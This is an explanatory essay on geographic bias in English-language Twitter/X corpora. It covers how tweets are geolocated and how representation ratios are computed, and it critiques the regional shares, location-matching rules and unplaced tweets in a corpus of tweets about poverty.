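# Geographic bias in English-language social-media corpora: which regions are over-represented, which are missing, and what this does to the models trained on them

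## How a tweet gets a location, and what counts as under-represented

A corpus is a collection of texts gathered for research or for training and testing computer systems. An English-language social-media corpus is geographically biased when its posts are distributed across places differently from the people it is meant to represent. English posts can come from Lagos, Leeds or Lahore, but in many collections a few rich countries supply most of them. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the authors it could locate in English hate-speech collections were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

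Many of these corpora come from Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023. Researchers download tweets through the platform's API, which supplies each tweet's text, time and account, along with a language code guessed by the platform's software. A typical collector requests tweets that contain any of a list of keywords and keeps those coded as English. Others skip the keywords and take a random sample. For *Tweets from Justin Bieber's Heart*, Hecht, Hong and colleagues (2011) gathered 62 million tweets from Twitter's sample feed in spring 2010 and used two language detectors to select about 32 million as English. Both keywords and language filters can skew where the collected tweets come from. Searching for an American word for a topic tends to return American tweets, and a language detector may exclude English tweets that contain a good deal of Hindi or Yoruba.

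People use such corpora to build hate-speech detectors. Annotators label some thousands of tweets as hateful or harmless, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) learns from the labels. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (Masis and O'Connor, 2024) lists other uses, including disaster response, disease surveillance and the comparison of attitudes between regions. Dictionary editors use these corpora too. The *Oxford English Dictionary* illustrates "chips mayai", an omelette with fried potatoes in it, with a tweet that a Tanzanian posted in 2020.

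### Coordinates, places and profiles

Researchers have mostly located tweets by their coordinates, their place field or the user location field in the author's profile. These give different kinds of information, which is easy to forget once researchers have converted them all to country names.

Coordinates are a latitude and longitude attached to a single tweet. Twitter originally designed them to come from the phone's positioning system and show where the author posted from. In June 2019 Twitter announced that it would remove the option to attach a precise position, but Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021) found in *Changes in Twitter geolocations* that most tweets with coordinates had come from Instagram even before the change. Someone who shares an Instagram post to Twitter can pick any location in the world, and Instagram passes on a point inside it. These coordinates therefore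 show the location the user chose, which may not be where they posted from. Under the guidelines that X updated in October 2026, an app that posts on a user's behalf can attach a place but no coordinates, though researchers can still read exact coordinates on the tweets that have them.

The place field holds a named place, anything from a café to a whole country, that the tweet's author picked from a list. The platform adds the country code, which makes it easy to count tweets by country. Twitter's own apps offer places near the phone, but according to X's developer page *Geo Objects*, a tagged tweet may be about the place rather than sent from it. Kruspe and colleagues put the share of tweets with a filled place field at between 0.5 and 2 percent. A tweet with coordinates or a filled place field is called a geotagged tweet.

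The user location field is a box in the account's profile where people can type anything, and researchers apply it to every tweet from that account. X's data dictionary gives the example "127.0.0.1", which is the address a computer uses for itself. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, examined 20 million users and found a recognisable place in 41.2 percent of profiles and an empty location field in 38.6 percent. The remaining fifth had typed something that did not match a standard list of place names.

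Geocoding converts a written description of a location into a country, a region or a pair of coordinates. Software does this badly when the description is not of a place. Hecht and colleagues took 1,380 profile entries in which human readers had found no usable geography and ran them through Yahoo's geocoder, which returned coordinates for 82 percent of them. It put "Middle Earth" in Texas and "BieberTown" in Missouri. A few examples cannot show which way such errors lean on average, but a geocoder that favours American place names would assign tweets from users with joke locations to the United States. The researchers also tried a much stricter method, which accepted only exact matches with the titles of Wikipedia articles. It placed none of the joke entries, but it also left out many people whose real home town did not match a title. An unlocated tweet is one that the chosen method cannot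 assign to any country, so the number of unlocated tweets depends on how strict the method is as well as on how much users disclose.

Suppose a nurse from Manila lives and works in Dubai, lists Manila in her profile, and posts a photograph while on holiday in London. The tweet's coordinates and place field give London, and Dubai appears nowhere. Her English is probably Philippine English. Real profiles also mix locations. Hecht and colleagues quote a man from California who described himself as stuck in Las Vegas, and 2.6 percent of the users in their sample named more than one location.

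For users with a single identifiable city in their profile, *Designing weighted and multiplex networks for deep learning user geolocation in Twitter* (2021) compares that city with the one where they usually geotagged their tweets. The two were within 10 kilometres of each other for 65 percent of these users and more than 161 kilometres apart for 25 percent. Masis and O'Connor cite an earlier comparison in which 15 percent of users were off by more than 1,000 kilometres. An error that large can still leave a user inside the United States or Australia, but would place them outside most other countries, so country totals are more reliable than city totals but can still be badly wrong. These comparisons also cover only people who geotag, who are an unusual minority.

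The right location field depends on the question. A rescue service needs to know where the phone is, so it needs the geotag. *Welcome or Not-Welcome* (2016), a study of reactions to refugees, relies on profiles because its subject is where users come from, and someone studying national kinds of English would probably do the same. Tonneau and colleagues use the geotag when there is one and the profile otherwise. This is a sensible way to locate far more tweets than geotags alone would allow, but the resulting counts mix the places where people tweeted with the places they list in their profiles.

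### The representation ratio

A country's share of a corpus means little on its own. One percent would be generous for New Zealand and absurdly low for India. The representation ratio sets the share against a reference population, the group with which one compares the corpus:

representation ratio = share of the corpus ÷ share of the reference population

A country is over-represented if its ratio is above 1 and under-represented if it is below 1. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 located tweets in a corpus, or 6 percent, come from an invented country, K. Tonneau and colleagues compare their collections with several populations, and doing the same for K, again with invented figures, leads to three different conclusions.

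| Reference population | K's share of that population | K's share of the corpus | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking users of the platform | 3% | 6% | 2.0 |
| English-speaking users of social media generally | 6% | 6% | 1.0 |
| All speakers of English | 12% | 6% | 0.5 |

The corpus is the same in every row. K's English speakers seldom use this platform, and the collector's keywords happened to catch those who do. K's share of the corpus is twice its share of platform users. Its share of platform users is a quarter of its share of English speakers (3 percent against 12). Multiplying the two factors gives 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so K's share of the corpus is half its share of English speakers. A collector can change the factor of 2 by choosing other keywords, but not the factor of 0.25, which depends on who joined the platform.

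A region is "under-represented" only in comparison with some population. For a moderation tool used only on the platform, the natural comparison is with the platform's users. If the corpus is supposed to represent public opinion, the comparison has to be with the public. If it is supposed to represent English, the comparison has to be with English speakers, and the result depends on who counts as a speaker. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cited an estimate in about 2020 that half of Nigeria's population knows at least some English. That would be about 100 million people, compared with about 125 million in India and most of the 320 million people in the United States. On those figures, a corpus in proportion to speakers would have about one Nigerian tweet for every three American ones. A stricter test of fluency would reduce Nigeria's share of speakers and so raise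 its ratio of tweets to speakers, even if the number of tweets stayed the same.

Medical researchers use the same kind of quotient to study who takes part in clinical trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* (2025) treats a group as under-represented when the quotient is below 0.8 and over-represented when it is above 1.2. These cut-offs are a convention and don't measure how much harm a given shortfall does.

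A small count and a low ratio are separate problems, although they often occur together. In a hypothetical corpus of 2,000 tweets with 20 from New Zealand, the country is over-represented, because it supplies 1 percent of the tweets and has far less than 1 percent of the world's English speakers. But 20 tweets are nearly useless for testing. If a classifier gets 16 of them right, its accuracy is 80 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. If a corpus of 2 million tweets had 20,000 from Nigeria, the share would also be 1 percent, which is far too low relative to Nigeria's share of English speakers. But 20,000 tweets are plenty for a careful test, and at the same accuracy the margin of error would be about half a point. Collecting more tweets in the same way raises the count but doesn't change the ratio. Changing the ratio requires sampling countries at different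 rates or weighting their tweets differently.

### Varieties of English

A geographically skewed corpus misreports opinions, and it can also weaken a language model because English has many varieties. A variety is English as people use it in a particular country or community, and varieties differ in vocabulary, grammar and what people mean by a phrase in context. Some words are unknown elsewhere, such as the Indian "prepone", to move a meeting to an earlier time. Familiar words with a local sense are harder to notice. *African Englishes in the Oxford English Dictionary* (Salazar, 2023) records that in East African English a "stage" is a bus stop and a person who is "pressed" needs the bathroom. *Freshman or Fresher?* (Kulkarni, Perozzi and Skiena, 2015) found that "test" nearly always means an exam in American tweets but usually means a long cricket match in Indian ones. A system trained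 mostly on American tweets may therefore miss the cricket sense.

Models do not always perform worse on English from poorer countries. In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) removed slang from example sentences and had seven small language models choose the missing expression from four options. The models were right 54 percent of the time for Indian English and 44 percent for Australian English. Large commercial models might do much better on both, but the higher score for Indian English is a reason not to infer harm from a region's share of the data alone.

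A user's country is a rough stand-in for their variety of English. Wong (2026), in *Language, Place, and Social Media*, studied New Zealand English on Reddit using posts from forums devoted to the country. Non-locals also post in those forums, and the hours at which people posted were a significant clue to who they were.

### Precision, recall and F1-score

Researchers need a way to score a classifier before they can say that a skew harms it. Simple accuracy is a poor choice when the target is rare. If 100 tweets in 1,000 are hateful, a program that never flags anything is right 90 percent of the time. Researchers therefore usually report precision, the fraction of flagged items that should have been flagged, and recall, the fraction of items that should have been flagged that actually were. If a detector flags 80 of the 1,000 tweets and 60 of those 80 are hateful, its precision is 60/80,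 or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.60.

The F1-score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the F1-score is 0.67. It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a system can't score well by excelling at one and neglecting the other. A detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10, and its F1-score would be only 0.18.

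F1-scores need care when compared between countries, because they depend partly on how common hate speech is in each sample. Suppose the same detector runs on 1,000 tweets from a country where only 20 are hateful. It again catches 60 percent of the hateful tweets, or 12, and wrongly flags the same small fraction of harmless ones, or about 22. Precision drops to 0.35 and F1 to 0.44, although the detector is just as accurate on each kind of tweet as before. A lower score abroad can mean that a system misclassifies the local English, or just that the local sample had less hate speech in it.

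To judge whether a corpus under-represents a region, readers need to know how its regional shares came about, how far the unlocated tweets could change them, and which reference population they are compared with. To find out whether under-representation hurts performance, researchers need to train a system mostly on the dominant regions, test it on the others, and see whether training on a more even corpus gives better results.

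## A corpus of tweets about poverty: how the regional shares came about

Between 25 August and 23 November 2022, researchers in the United States and Canada collected English tweets that mentioned poor people. They used the tweets in two papers. *The Crime of Being Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares how often people in eight countries connect poverty with crime. For *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025), the researchers labelled 1,816 of the tweets by hand and published them as a dataset called DRAX (Direct and Reported Aporophobia on X). Aporophobia is the philosopher Adela Cortina's word for rejection of and contempt for the poor.

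North America supplied 26 percent of the collected tweets, Europe about 7 percent, and Africa, South Asia and Oceania about 1 percent each. The rest, over 62 percent, were grouped as Other. These shares partly reflect who was tweeting about poverty in English that autumn, but also the search terms and how the researchers read people's profiles.

### Search terms and filters

The researchers started with words from social psychology, websites and thesauruses, tried them out on a week of tweets, and dropped any that returned very few tweets or a lot of irrelevant ones. Twelve terms remained. Five used "poor": "the poor" (as a noun), and "poor" followed by "people", "ppl", "folks" or "families". The other seven were "homeless", "low-income", "lower class", "disadvantaged", "underprivileged", "welfare recipients" and "on welfare". The researchers left out "poor" on its own because it also turns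 up in phrases like "poor taste", and "trailer trash" and "scrounger" because people mostly use such words as personal insults.

Dropping rare terms works against countries with few tweets. An expression that only Kenyans use will return few results, however common it is in Kenya, because few of the tweets come from there. The remaining list leans towards North American usage. It lacks "on benefits", which someone in Britain is more likely to write than "on welfare", and "slum dwellers", which an Indian may well use for the urban poor. Curto and colleagues acknowledge that their terms are standard English and may have missed regional ones, but they don't estimate how many tweets they missed in each country.

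To remove commercial and automated posts, the team then discarded retweets, duplicates, tweets with links to other sites, tweets with more than five hashtags, and all tweets from accounts with "bot" in their name. It is unclear from the published description whether the program looked for the letters "bot" anywhere in a name. If it did, it also discarded tweets from people called Abbott or Botha, which is a common surname in South Africa.

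The rule also catches only automated accounts that call themselves bots. ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, has described accounts that behave much like bots and post only about the sect leader Gurmeet Ram Rahim Singh, including his good works. That campaign came later, but if a similar one was running in autumn 2022, it could have added hundreds of near-identical sentences about helping the poor to the Indian sample of 14,029 sentences. The same number would hardly affect the US sample of 326,993.

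### From a profile to a region

The researchers located tweets by their place field, but only about 2 percent of tweets had it filled in. For the rest, they used the user location field. About 60 percent of tweets came from accounts that had filled in this field, close to the 61 percent of users who had done so in Huang and Carley's much larger sample.

Since people can type anything there, the team used simple string matching, searching the text for entries on a list. The program first looked for the names of the most frequently mentioned countries. If it found none, it looked for US states and Canadian provinces, in full or as two-letter abbreviations, and for major cities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Tweets that matched nothing went into Other.

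The table applies these rules to eight profile entries, assuming that none of the tweets has a place field. The outcomes are inferences from the published description, not an error rate that the researchers report, and their program may differ in its details.

| Profile entry | What the rules find | Region assigned | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, TX | two-letter code for Texas | North America | yes |
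| Toronto | major Canadian city | North America | yes |
| Nairobi, Kenya | country name | Africa | yes |
| Lagos | nothing | Other | no, should be Africa |
| Mumbai | nothing | Other | no, should be South Asia |
| Sydney | nothing | Other | no, should be Oceania |
| Perth, WA | two-letter code for Washington | North America | no, should be Oceania |
| somewhere on Earth | nothing, if the program respects capitals | Other | yes |

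Both North Americans are assigned to the right region even though neither named their country. Of the five people elsewhere, only the one who typed "Kenya" is assigned correctly. The users in Lagos, Mumbai and Sydney are left out of their regions' counts. The user in Perth, who wrote "WA" for Western Australia, is counted in North America instead of Oceania.

Other abbreviations cause the same confusion. The TN in "Chennai, TN" is the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but it could also be Tennessee. "Bangalore, IN" looks like a town in Indiana and "Berlin, DE" like one in Delaware. If the program ignored capitals, ordinary English words would match as well, since "on" is Ontario, "in" is Indiana and "me" is Maine. It could then assign "Somewhere on Earth", which Curto and colleagues quote as an example of a creative profile, to Canada.

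Matching parts of words could also inflate the count for India, because "Indiana" begins with "India" and the program checks country names first. Requiring whole words and capital letters would prevent most of these mistakes, but not the ones for Perth or Chennai, where the abbreviation is a separate word in capitals.

Curto and colleagues listed cities from only three countries because, they say, people rarely mention major cities elsewhere without adding the country. If so, most users in Lagos write "Lagos, Nigeria" and the rules find them. The team may well have seen this in the data, but they give no figures, and the pattern is easy to misjudge from a list of common profile entries. In a collection with so many Americans, "Nairobi" on its own would be rare even if most Kenyans wrote it that way. The relevant figure is the proportion of Kenyan users who leave out "Kenya", which one could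 find only by looking at Kenyan profiles separately.

Americans often leave out their country when they fill in the location field. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015), which matched tweets to US counties, relied on the two most common formats, a city alone and a city with a two-letter state. The poverty team's rules cover both formats for the United States but neither for India or Australia.

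A longer list might not have helped much with English tweets. In *Changes in Tweet Geolocation over Time*, Zhang, DeLucia and Dredze (2022) tested a longer one in Carmen, a program that locates tweets by looking up places in a database. The original database had 7,041 entries and leaned towards the United States because its developers had built it from tweets posted between 2009 and 2012. The researchers replaced it with 73,921 entries from GeoNames, an open directory of places around the world. The share of tweets that Carmen could locate rose from 32 percent to about 42 percent for languages other than English, but stayed at roughly 49 percent for English.

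This is some evidence that the poverty team lost less than the table suggests, but I would not lean on it heavily.

Carmen's old database already had entries for 184 countries and 4,401 cities, so it was far less lopsided than a list with cities from three countries. A country that supplies few English tweets could also see a large gain that barely changes the average over all of them.

The poverty team could have used their own data to estimate the error rate of their profile rules for each country. About 2 percent of the tweets had a place field, and many of the users who posted them must have filled in a profile location too. The team could have run the rules on those tweets and compared the results with the place field. They could also have used Twitter's own geocoding of plausible profile entries, which Kruspe and colleagues describe.

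### What the regions contain

The 2024 paper gives counts of sentences by country, because the team split each tweet into sentences and kept only those that contained a search term. A tweet with several such sentences counts more than once, so the shares below only approximate shares of tweets.

| Location | Sentences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 326,993 | 24.0% |
| United Kingdom | 80,947 | 5.9% |
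| Canada | 32,978 | 2.4% |
| India | 14,029 | 1.0% |
| Nigeria | 10,529 | 0.8% |
| Australia | 9,698 | 0.7% |
| South Africa | 7,729 | 0.6% |
| Kenya | 3,378 | 0.2% |
| Other locations | 337,252 | 24.7% |
| No location information | 539,365 | 39.6% |
| Total | 1,362,898 | 100% |

The corpus has 31 American sentences for every Nigerian one. If it were proportional to the estimates of English speakers given earlier, it would have about three. Part of the difference comes from who uses Twitter and who talks about poverty there. The matching rules may explain some of the rest, because an unknown number of Nigerian sentences are probably among the "other locations".

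The regions cover fewer countries than their names suggest. "North America" is the United States and Canada, so tweets from Mexico and Jamaica go into Other. "Africa" is Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Uganda and Ghana. "South Asia" is India, Pakistan and the Philippines, which is in Southeast Asia, and leaves out Bangladesh and Sri Lanka. "Europe" is mostly the United Kingdom and Ireland, and "Oceania" is Australia and New Zealand. The researchers reasonably chose countries with enough English tweets to study, but a result for "Africa" does not cover Tanzania or Zimbabwe.

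Most regions' data also comes largely from one country. The United States supplies 91 percent of the North American sentences. Among the tweets the team later labelled for DRAX, the United Kingdom supplies 88 percent of those from Europe, Australia 79 percent of those from Oceania, and India 66 percent of those from South Asia. Only 18 labelled tweets come from the Philippines, so its odd placement makes little difference to the results.

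The African sample is more mixed, and its make-up differs between the two papers. Nigeria supplies 49 percent of the sentences from the three African countries in the table and South Africa 36 percent, but among the labelled African tweets, South Africa supplies 49 percent and Nigeria 26 percent. This is probably because the team picked tweets for labelling from topics such as crime and drug abuse, which may be more common in South African posts about poverty. Any comparison of "Africa" across the two papers is therefore between a sample drawn most heavily from Nigeria and one drawn most heavily from South Africa.

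### Comparing eight countries

Curto and colleagues measured how often people who write about the poor also mention crime. They counted a sentence if it linked poor people as a group with crime, or if it described the law as treating the poor more harshly. They also counted sentences that criticised these attitudes, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the public is hostile to the poor. The team tested three language models on sentences they had labelled by hand, chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used it to classify all 486,281 sentences from the eight countries.

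The United States had the highest rate, at 9.1 percent, followed by Canada (7.6), Kenya (5.4), Australia (5.0), South Africa (4.9), the United Kingdom (4.8), Nigeria (4.7) and India (2.6). The researchers compared these rates with each country's poverty, crime, inequality and unemployment. South Africa had the highest crime, inequality and unemployment of the eight, yet its rate was about half that of the United States. They concluded that economic conditions don't explain the pattern, and suggested that Americans and Canadians blame the poor more because they think of their countries as lands of opportunity.

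American and Canadian posts more often described homeless people as criminals or addicts and called for removing them from the streets, while posts from Nigeria, Kenya and India more often complained that laws apply only to the poor.

Unequal sample sizes affect the country rates less than one might expect. If each sentence were an independent observation, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points for the United States, 0.3 for India and 0.8 for Kenya. The true margins are wider, because some people post many similar sentences, but the gap between the United States and India is 6.5 points. The five countries in the middle, however, lie within 0.7 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

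The imbalance matters much more when the countries are pooled. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 7.8 percent of the sentences across all eight countries, but the unweighted average of the eight country rates is 5.5 percent. Two thirds of all the sentences are American, so the pooled figure mostly reflects the American rate and shouldn't be quoted as the rate for English-language Twitter.

Pooling also affected the search for themes. The researchers ran a topic model, a program that groups similar sentences, on the 38,034 flagged sentences from all eight countries together. By the reported rates, about 30,000 of these were American and only about 180 were Kenyan. The researchers required each topic to contain at least 100 sentences, so a concern found only in Kenya would have needed to appear in more than half of the flagged Kenyan sentences to form a topic. The finding that Kenyans complain about unfair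 laws may be right, but the program could hardly have found a theme that Kenyans did not share with countries that had more flagged sentences.

The rates may also not measure the same thing everywhere. The collection period included the campaign for the American midterm elections of November 2022, in which crime was a major issue. One topic in the full collection groups the words "crime", "gas", "prices", "inflation" and "border", which seem to match the issues of that campaign. Some of the American lead may reflect the campaign rather than a lasting belief about opportunity.

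The classifier, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is another source of doubt. The researchers labelled 50 random sentences from each country by hand, and only 12 of the 400, or 3 percent, connected poverty with crime. At the rates the model reported for each country, a sample like this would contain about 22. The gap suggests that the model flags too many sentences, though 12 is a small number. The model was right on 97 percent of the 400, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored the same. With only one or two true cases per country on average, the test can't show whether the model overcounts more in American posts than in Indian ones.

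Finally, the comparison uses only the 36 percent of sentences that the rules assigned to one of the eight countries. The missing sentences may differ from the ones that the rules found, which could bias a country's rate. For example, someone who writes "Mumbai, India" might have foreign readers in mind more often than someone who writes "Mumbai", and might write about poverty differently.

If the rules found only half of the Indian sentences, the missing half could conceivably have a rate of 6.8 percent, which would make India's true rate equal to Nigeria's 4.7 percent. To match the American rate, the missing half would need a rate of 15.6 percent, six times the rate in the half that the rules found. People whom the rules wrongly placed in the United States are unlikely to have created the gap either, because if they wrote like others in their own countries, they lowered the American rate.

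## The tweets that cannot be placed: how much they could change the picture

The poverty team's published counts place 36 percent of the sentences in one of eight countries and leave the other 876,617 unplaced, more than two for every American sentence. The collection is far more lopsided than its published shares suggest if most of the unplaced sentences are American too, but less lopsided if a great many come from Lagos and Mumbai.

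### Why a location goes missing

Some users leave the location field empty, and some type words that name no place, such as "somewhere on Earth". Others name a real place that the program doesn't recognize, such as "Lagos" under the poverty team's rules, or live in a country that the researchers left off their list, such as Jamaica. A longer list of places would recover the users in Lagos and Jamaica, but researchers can only guess from other evidence where users in the first two groups live.

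Curto and colleagues counted 539,365 sentences with no location information and 337,252 from "other locations". Since about 60 percent of tweets came from accounts that had filled in the location field, "other locations" seems to cover every entry that the rules couldn't match to one of the eight countries. The category therefore mixes jokes, unrecognised cities and other countries such as Ireland, Ghana and Pakistan, and the published counts don't separate them.

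*The Geography of Information Diffusion in Online Discourse on Europe and Migration* (Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024) gives a rough idea of the proportions in another collection, 32.5 million tweets in several languages from 7.8 million accounts, gathered in spring 2021. Sixty percent of the users had filled in the location field. The researchers matched these entries against United Nations lists of countries and of cities with more than 400,000 people, and could place 38 percent of all users. They then checked 370 of the filled-in fields by hand. About 20 percent named no location. The automatic matching had missed a real location in about 12 percent and chosen the wrong country in 1.6 percent, for example by placing the Colombian city of Cartagena de Indias in India.

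At those rates, of every 100 users, 40 left the field empty, about 12 typed something that was not a place, and about 7 named a place that the program missed. If a fifth of the filled-in fields in the poverty collection also named no place, they would account for about 165,000 sentences, or half of "other locations". The other half would name real places, either outside the eight countries or inside them but missed. This is only a guess at the scale, because the two collections differ in language and subject.

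If the people who are easy to place differ from the rest, even a large sample of them can be unrepresentative. Leonardelli and Tonelli nevertheless treat their 3 million placed users as a representative sample because there are so many of them.

### Three shares and their limits

The United States and Canada together supply 359,971 sentences, while Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya supply 21,636. Each group's share of the collection depends on which sentences the total includes, so the table shows the shares under different totals.

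| Total used | Sentences in the total | United States and Canada | Three African countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 1,362,898 | 26% | 1.6% |
| Sentences with some location information | 823,533 | 44% | 2.6% |
| Sentences placed in the eight countries | 486,281 | 74% | 4.4% |

All three North American figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the corpus. The 26 percent figure counts every unplaced sentence as if it came from outside North America. The 74 percent figure excludes the empty fields and everyone in Ireland, Jamaica and the Philippines. Whichever total is used, there are about 17 North American sentences for each African one.

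One can also ask how far the unplaced sentences could move these shares at the very most. Assume that the rules made no mistakes with the sentences they did place. North America's share is lowest if none of the unplaced sentences belong to it and highest if all of them do:

lowest: 359,971 ÷ 1,362,898 = 26 percent

highest: (359,971 + 876,617) ÷ 1,362,898 = 91 percent

For the three African countries, the same calculation gives 1.6 percent and 66 percent. Without an assumption about who posted the unplaced tweets, the counts can't rule out any share between these limits, although the two regions can't both reach their upper limits and nobody thinks all the unplaced tweets are African. The counts also show that the published shares of 26 percent for North America and about 1 percent for Africa are minimums, and both true shares are probably higher.

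The overall picture would change only if a large number of the unplaced sentences came from the three African countries. For these countries to make up 10 percent of the collection, about 115,000 of the unplaced sentences would have to come from them, more than five times as many as were placed there by the rules.

### When the placed tweets can stand for the rest

A researcher who drops the unplaced tweets and reports shares of the remainder is assuming that locations are missing at random. In its simplest form, this means that a tweet from Kenya is as likely to be placed as a tweet from the United States. When it isn't, the ratio between two countries is off by a factor that is easy to write down:

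ratio among placed tweets = true ratio × (first country's placement rate ÷ second country's placement rate)

The placed part of the poverty collection has 31 American sentences for every Nigerian one. If the rules placed 60 percent of the American sentences but only 30 percent of the Nigerian ones, the true ratio would be about 15 to 1. For the true ratio to be 3 to 1, as the earlier estimates of English speakers imply, the rules would have to place Americans ten times as often as Nigerians, say 60 percent against 6. A program that knows no Nigerian cities could conceivably do that badly, but only if nearly all Nigerians left the location field empty or left out "Nigeria", and leaving out the country is rare there, according to Curto and colleagues. Missing locations could easily halve the American lead over Nigeria, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

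Statisticians usually mean something less strict by "missing at random". Placement rates may differ between groups that the researcher can observe, as long as they don't depend on country within each group. Suppose people who tweet about homelessness fill in their profiles less often than people who tweet about taxes, but Americans and Kenyans who tweet about the same subject fill them in equally often. If the two countries discussed these subjects to different extents, the raw shares would be wrong, but the researcher could correct them by weighting the placed tweets on each subject to match the total number of tweets on it. Such weighting doesn't help if Americans and Kenyans who tweet about the same subject fill in their profiles at different rates.

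Even if the simplest form held exactly for the eight countries, 74 percent would be North America's share of the sentences from those countries, not of the whole collection, because the eight-country total leaves out users in Ireland, Ghana and every other country.

### Are the missing tweets American?

Curto and colleagues suspect that a large portion of the tweets without an identifiable location come from the United States. They base this on the content of the DRAX tweets in the Other group and how the annotators labelled them. A tweet is "direct" if its author expresses hostility to the poor, "reporting" if it describes or criticises the hostility of others, and "none" otherwise. The percentages below come from their counts.

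| Group | Labelled tweets | Direct | Reporting | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 377 | 34% | 36% | 30% |
| Other | 379 | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| Europe | 361 | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| Oceania | 229 | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Africa | 268 | 25% | 41% | 35% |
| South Asia | 202 | 18% | 47% | 36% |

The first two rows are almost identical. That fits the conjecture, but a blend of regions could look similar. The smallest plausible North American share of Other depends on which regions the rest resembles. In the four regions outside North America combined, 24 percent of tweets are direct. If half of Other were North American and half resembled those four regions, about 29 percent of it would be direct. The actual figure is 35 percent, and with samples of this size, a gap of nearly six points is about the most that chance would normally produce. On this assumption, at least half of Other is North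 American. If the rest resembled the European tweets, the North American share could be as small as a fifth.

The sampling method weakens the comparison. The team picked 15 topics and tried to draw equal numbers of tweets from every region for each topic, but some regions had too few tweets on some topics. North America and Other, the two largest groups, probably filled nearly all their quotas, which would give them almost the same mix of topics. South Asia, with 202 tweets, must have fallen well short on several. The share of direct hostility varies widely by topic, so part of the match between North America and Other may come from the sampling. Europe, with 361 tweets, is the fairest comparison, and its labels differ from those of Other by an amount that chance alone would produce about one time in 25.

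The labelled tweets also come only from topics that the researchers considered relevant to hostility, such as crime, drugs and refugees, so an unlocated tweet about school meals, for example, could not have been selected.

For the 2024 paper, the team also collected 1.9 million sentences about the rich, using search terms such as "millionaires" and "wealthy", which allows another check. Accounts with no location information wrote 72 sentences about the poor for every 100 about the rich, compared with 71 for American accounts, 60 for British, 39 for Nigerian and 86 for Indian. The closeness to the American figure adds little evidence that the unlocated accounts are mostly American, because the figure for "other locations" is 73, although that group must contain many people outside the United States. A mixture of British and Indian accounts could also produce 72.

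Posting times would be a better test, because every tweet has one even if its author discloses no location. Nine in the evening in California is mid-morning in India. If the unlocated tweets followed the same daily pattern as the American ones, most of them would probably come from the Americas.

The conjecture is plausible for now, though less so for "other locations" than for the empty fields, because the rules already cover most of the ways Americans write their location. North America would supply 39 percent of the collection if a fifth of all the unplaced sentences came from there, and 59 percent if half did.

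### Who discloses a location

Disclosure rates by country are hard to measure, because one would need to know the country of the people who don't disclose it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* compares languages instead. It found that 3 percent of users who mostly wrote in Korean had posted at least one geotagged tweet, compared with 10 percent for Japanese, 30 percent for English and 42 percent for Indonesian. So tenfold differences in disclosure exist, at least for geotags. But the comparison can't show how disclosure differs among countries whose users tweet in English, because the English figure combines Americans, Indians and Nigerians.

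In *Where in the World are You?*, Graham, Hale and Gaffney (2013) examined the profiles of 1,000 users from each of four cities. These users had all posted geotagged tweets in late 2011, so the locations of those tweets were already known.

| City | Location field empty | Google's geocoder placed the profile in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 20% | 44% |
| Tokyo | 17% | 42% |
| Montreal | 14% | 56% |
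| San Diego | 13% | 41% |

Users in Cairo left the location field empty somewhat more often than users in San Diego, but Google's geocoder, which covers the whole world, did slightly better in Cairo. Neither difference is close to the tenfold gap that would erase the American lead over Nigeria. But the sample is old and covers only people who geotag, many of whom were not writing in English.

Graham and colleagues also read the entries that both Google's and Yahoo's geocoders had failed to place in the right city. Users had named a real place elsewhere in 36 percent of these entries and had given nothing specific enough to locate in 24 percent. In another 21 percent, they had named a larger area that contained the city, such as Japan or California, which would not distort a count by country. In about 6 percent, they had named the right city in a form that neither geocoder could process, most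 often an abbreviation.

The same paper reports that Hecht and colleagues found 18 percent of profile locations empty in their 2010 sample. In the two larger studies, from 2019 and 2024, the figure was about 40 percent. The studies sampled users differently, so the difference doesn't establish a trend, but the older figure is not a reliable basis for planning a collection today.

Disclosure is uneven within countries too. In *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015) assigned 2.6 million American users who geotag to census neighbourhoods and found that they were not distributed like the population. There were more geotagging users in cities, near the coasts and further east, and in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more young people, or large Asian, Black or Hispanic populations. After the researchers allowed for these factors, a neighbourhood's population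 no longer predicted how many geotagging users it had.

The choice of location field also affects what kind of English ends up in the corpus. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* compares users located by coordinates with users located by profile in the ten largest American metropolitan areas. The profile users were about two years older on average, and 49 percent of them were women, compared with 52 percent of the others. Non-standard words typical of a particular city were about one and a half times as common in the tweets with coordinates. Age explains part of this difference. The paper also suggests that programs may fail to locate people who write "Pixburgh" or "ATL" for Pittsburgh or Atlanta in their profiles, and that these people may use more local language in their tweets. A Nigerian who writes "Lasgidi", a nickname for Lagos, could drop out of a corpus for the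 same reason. The remaining Nigerian tweets would then be closer to standard English than Nigerian tweets in general.

### Geotags before and after 2019

Whether users could share their location sometimes depended on the platform. *Mapping the global Twitter heartbeat* (Leetaru, 2013) covers a tenth of all tweets from 39 days in autumn 2012. At that time the place field was available in only a few countries, and in Africa only tweets from South Africa and Morocco had places. Users could attach coordinates nearly everywhere, but 1 percent of users posted two thirds of all tweets with any location data.

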